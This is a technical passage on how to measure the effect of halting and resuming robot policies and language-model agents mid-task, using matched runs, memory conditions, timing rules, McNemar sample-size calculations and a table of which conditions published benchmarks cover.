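Some training systems pause agents for a different reason, which is to avoid waiting for slow attempts. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many tasks at once, and a few attempts take far longer than the rest. If 63 attempts finish in ten minutes and one needs two hours, waiting for the last one delays the next update by 110 minutes. The system can instead pause the long attempt, train the model on the finished ones, and let the updated model continue from the saved text and workspace.

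The new version then inherits work from a slightly older one, so each pause is technically a handover. The system has to record which version wrote each part, because the new model might have been more or less likely to choose the same actions. A common correction multiplies an action's effect on training by this ratio, usually with an upper limit:

probability of the action under the new version / its probability under the version that chose it

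The internal values that the old version computed while reading the history are also out of date, much like stored memory in R2D2, and the system can recompute them from the text.

Such pauses save computing time but probably teach the agent little about resumption, because the history is complete, the two versions behave almost alike, and the system is designed to keep everything else the same. The agent would get useful practice only if something changed while it waited, such as an access token expiring, and the reward depended on noticing the change. Researchers could test whether the pauses teach anything more by training one model with them and one without, then giving both the same half-finished tasks.

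## How to measure the effect of a halt

To tell whether training helps a policy resume, or whether a halt does any harm, researchers have to separate the effect of the halt from the effects of everything else that changes with it. They can do this with matched runs, which are identical up to the moment of the planned halt.

### Two example tasks

In the first example, a physical robot arm puts a mug and then a plate in a dish rack. An operator stops the arm for ten minutes as the gripper approaches the mug.

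In the second example, a coding agent fixes how a web shop totals orders, runs the tests, and emails a customer to say whether an order of 60 qualifies for free shipping. Its harness halts it overnight between the edit and the tests.

| | Robot arm | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | The arm keeps moving | The agent runs the tests immediately |
| Halt, memory kept | The policy keeps its stored images | The agent keeps its full history |
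| Halt, memory cleared | The policy restarts without stored images | The agent restarts with only the request and the files |
| Halt, memory summarised | The policy receives a list of completed steps | The agent receives a note about its earlier work |

Each row needs two runs, one in which nothing else changes and one in which the environment also changes, for a total of eight conditions. In the second run, somebody moves the robot's mug or, in the agent's case, a colleague lowers the threshold for free shipping from 100 to 50. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes this threshold change. The agent had read the old threshold, did not observe the edit, and wrongly answered that an order of 60 did not qualify.

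The restart should add nothing beyond the halt itself, because even a short prompt can change the outcome. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) branched runs of a text-based household simulation from identical states. When the agent already had correct information, asking it to reconsider its plan lowered success by 14.9 percentage points. Making it take an extra look around without showing it the result lowered success by 6.0 points. If a harness always sends a message at a restart, the run without a halt should receive the same message at the same moment.

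### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does stopping do harm by itself? | Halt with memory kept against no halt, with nothing else changing |
| How much does the policy need its memory? | Memory cleared against memory kept, after a pure pause |
| Can a summary replace the memory? | Memory summarised against memory kept, after a pure pause |
| Does the change do harm by itself? | Change against no change, without a halt |
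| Does a halt make the change harder to handle? | Loss from the change with a halt against loss from the change without one |
| Does old memory mislead the policy? | Memory cleared against memory kept, after a pause with changes |

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of runs with no halt and no change, 76% after a halt with no change, 70% when somebody moves the mug without a halt, and 58% when somebody moves it during a halt. The halt alone lowers the success rate by 4 points, and moving the mug alone lowers it by 10. Together they lower it by 22, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who tested only the 80% and 58% conditions would attribute all 22 points to the halt.

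A change during a halt looks the same as a change without one to an agent whose history contains no dates. If the agent's memory is intact and the rest of the resume state is the same, one set of runs can cover both conditions.

How well an agent resumes from a summary depends on who decides what goes into it. In a pilot for *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent started a job that would take hours, ended its turn and later resumed. With the longest history, it succeeded in all 20 runs when it could reread everything, but in only 1 of 20 when it had a note whose contents it had chosen. When the note was based on a checklist of the necessary facts, the agent again succeeded in all 20 runs. With the shortest history, the agent's own notes also worked every time, so a test with only short tasks would have missed the problem.

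The length of the halt can matter too. In 40 matched cases from Su and colleagues' appointment experiment, the agent looked up the date. On the day before the appointment, all 40 answers correctly treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after the appointment, 17 answers still treated it as upcoming, which was wrong. In a version where the software supplied the date, this error rose from 18 of 93 answers after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

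A harness can set a virtual clock forward, so testing an overnight halt does not require waiting overnight. Tests on a physical robot have to run at least some pauses at full length, because the motors cool and the arm may sag in real time.

### When the halt falls and which runs count

Testers should choose when to halt a run by a rule that does not depend on whether the run succeeds. KC and Budathoki used events that software can detect, such as the first edit after a failed test. Only 31 of their 75 tasks reached that event, and these may have been harder than the rest, since the first fix had failed. A comparison of early and late halts should therefore include only tasks that reach both halt points.

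The rule should also place some halts in the middle of a step. Tang and colleagues interrupted the agent during the stages of a procedure, because an agent stopped between stages can begin the next one. The robot test could include one halt as the gripper nears the mug and another while the arm is carrying it.

Testing only tasks that the policy completes without a halt makes any disturbance look more harmful, because it leaves out failures that the disturbance might turn into successes. Among 93 tasks that Xiao and colleagues' agent had completed, an extra look with nothing changed caused six failures, a loss of 6.5 percentage points. The agent had failed another 13 tasks, and the extra look turned two of these into successes. Over all 106 tasks, the loss was (6 − 2) / 106, or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval included zero. In a second set of 100 tasks, there was no net loss.

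Some runs end before the halt is due. In Pakdamansavoji's experiments, making the gripper drop a block lowered success by 4.9 points in the cases where the drop happened, but by only 1.6 points over all planned cases. Both comparisons are fair because matched runs are identical until the drop is due, so the same cases are missing from each condition. The first figure measures the harm per drop, while the second also depends on how often the policy was holding a block. A report should give both figures and count a run that ended early as having the same result in every condition.

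### Clocks, budgets and restored states

Unless the task has a real deadline, the clock for its time limit should stop during the halt, because a long halt would otherwise make every run fail. The step limit should count only the policy's own actions and be the same in every condition. If halted runs fail more often because they reach the step limit, testers can repeat them with a higher limit to find out whether the halt made the policy slower or unable to finish.

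A restart should not reset an agent's budget. When Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed a research agent after a crash, they added the estimated cost of the crashed run to the agent's total spending.

The test environment should keep running while the policy computes its first action after a restart. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent had to click on a balloon drifting across a screen at two pixels per second. It hit the balloon in every trial when it kept its original click, but missed every time when it restarted its computation from a newer image, because of the extra delay. Restarting worked in 99% of trials when the balloon jumped to a new place and stayed there. A simulator that froze the drifting balloon during the computation would have hidden the misses.

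Testers also need to check that a restored state equals the original. If only the halted runs in CALVIN began from a restored state, testers would mistake the resulting shift of up to one centimetre for an effect of the halt. Pakdamansavoji replays each run from the beginning and also fixes the random numbers that the policy uses, so that it draws the same actions again.

Testers can't repeat a run exactly on a physical robot, but they can mark the starting positions of the mug and plate on the table, run the conditions in random order, and measure the arm's joint angles before and after each pause. Paired runs will then share a starting layout but not an identical history, so chance will cause more differences between them than in a simulator.

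Language agents can also behave differently across identical runs. Su and colleagues repeated 48 cases, and in 13 of them the repetitions did not all agree on whether the appointment was still upcoming. Running the no-halt condition twice shows how often two runs disagree by chance.

### What to record besides success

Testers can look for repeated and omitted actions by scoring the policy against the three conditions that Deng and colleagues set for a valid continuation. The policy should act from the actual state, preserve completed work and finish what remains. For the coding agent, testers can count emails on the mail server. Whatever the agent reports, it omitted the action if there is no email and repeated it if there are two. A robot might omit an action by skipping the plate, or repeat one by taking the mug out of the rack and putting it in again.

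Testers should record both whether the policy rechecks a fact and whether it acts on the result. When the request did not include the date, four of the models in Su and colleagues' study looked it up in 157 of 168 answers, but they did not always use the result. After the restart, the coding agent should reread the threshold and then use the new value in its email. The robot should take a new image and then reach for the mug's new position.

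Testers should report extra steps separately for each combination of outcomes with and without the halt, because an average over all runs can obscure opposite effects. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 0.8 more actions when users added a detail. It took 3.9 fewer in cases where it succeeded both with and without the message, but 21.8 more in the four cases where it failed only with the message. Testers should also count the work of preparing for the halt. With the longest history in *The Agent Board*, a checklist note cut the prompt at the restart from 8,308 tokens to 639. But after adding the tokens used to write the note, the total was 10,978, compared with 9,401 for rereading the history.

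**Damage** covers anything the policy cannot undo, such as a broken mug, a deleted file or a second payment. A run can complete its task and still cause damage, so testers should record the two separately.

**The next task.** The robot should go on to the plate after dealing with the mug. A pure pause leaves the scene the same as in the run without a halt, so worse performance with the plate would suggest that the halt had a lasting effect on the policy or the arm. After a pause with changes, the right comparison is a run with the same change but no halt, because a knocked camera would make the plate harder to pick up with or without a halt.

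People who score the runs should not know which ones included a halt. Testers can cut the pause out of the robot's video.

### How many pairs a test needs

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare success or failure in matched pairs. It uses only the pairs with different outcomes. Let a be the share of pairs that fail only when halted and b the share that fail only when not halted. Their sum is D = a + b, and the effect of the halt is δ = a − b. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses this formula by Connor (1987):

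n = (1.96 × √D + 0.842 × √(D − δ²))² / δ²

If 20% of pairs fail only when halted and 6% fail only when not halted, then D = 0.26 and δ = 0.14:

n = (1.96 × √0.26 + 0.842 × √0.2404)² / 0.0196 ≈ 101.7

The test therefore needs 102 pairs. If the shares are 13% and 8%, it needs 657. The total share of pairs with different outcomes is similar in both examples, but the effect is 5 points instead of 14, and the required number of pairs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect.

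The table adds three calculations based on results from the two simulator benchmarks, where the disturbance was a mid-task change instead of a halt.

| Example | Fail only when disturbed | Fail only when undisturbed | Net loss | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | 20% | 6% | 14 points | 102 |
| Small effect | 13% | 8% | 5 points | 657 |
| MolmoAct2, from Zhang and colleagues | 16.7% | 3.3% | 13.4 points | 86 |
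| FLOWER, from Pakdamansavoji | 5.0% | 0.4% | 4.6 points | 202 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor, from Pakdamansavoji | 9.8% | 3.7% | 6.1 points | 283 |

Although FLOWER's loss is smaller than 3D Diffuser Actor's, it needs fewer pairs because its outcomes seldom changed in the opposite direction. A small pilot can provide rough values of a and b for a new policy.

Random variation raises the number of pairs needed. If chance reverses the outcome in another 5% of pairs in each direction, the shares in the first example become 25% and 11%. The effect is still 14 points, but the test now needs 142 pairs. The number also depends on the version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction detect real effects considerably less often than the ordinary version, so they need more pairs.

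The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten halts at different points in one task do not give ten independent pairs, because the halted runs are all paired with the same run without a halt.

Failing to find a significant effect does not show that a halt is harmless. Testers should decide in advance how large a drop in success rate would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules it out. Suppose only the halted run fails in 5% of pairs, and only the unhalted run fails in another 5%. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 percentage points, which rules out a 5-point drop but not a 2-point one.

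On the physical robot, 102 ten-minute pauses take 17 hours, so all six conditions with a halt would take 102 hours. It would make sense to start with the pure pause with memory kept, and test the other conditions on fewer cases or in a simulator.

### Which conditions published tests cover

In the table, "open" marks a condition that none of the listed tests includes. The robot column covers only simulators, so laboratories and robot makers may have tested some of the open conditions on physical arms.

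| Condition | Simulated robots | Language agents |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, no change | Covered: Zhang and colleagues, Pakdamansavoji | Covered: *ContinuityBench* |
| No halt, with a change | Covered: Zhang and colleagues, Pakdamansavoji | Partly: *When Users Change Their Mind* (new requests), *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (one file) |
| Pure pause, memory kept | Partly: Wen and colleagues (very short holds), *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (pause after a disturbance) | Partly: Su and colleagues (no half-finished action), *ContinuityBench* (full action history plus a summary) |
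| Pure pause, memory cleared | Partly: *FailPoint-X* (only from failing states) | Covered: *ContinuityBench*, KC and Budathoki |
| Pure pause, memory summarised | Open | Covered: *ContinuityBench*, KC and Budathoki |
| Pause with changes, memory kept | Open | Partly: *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (only the decision to check again) |
| Pause with changes, memory cleared | Open | Open |
| Pause with changes, memory summarised | Open | Open |

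The easiest gap to close is the pure pause, in which the world stays the same and the policy keeps its memory. For a language agent, researchers would only need to stop the harness mid-task, restore everything and compare the result with an uninterrupted run. In a robot simulator, they could set the arm's speed to zero, let simulated time pass and release the policy with its memory intact. They could then add the same pause to existing benchmarks with mid-task changes, to test what happens when the world changes during a halt and the policy keeps its memory.
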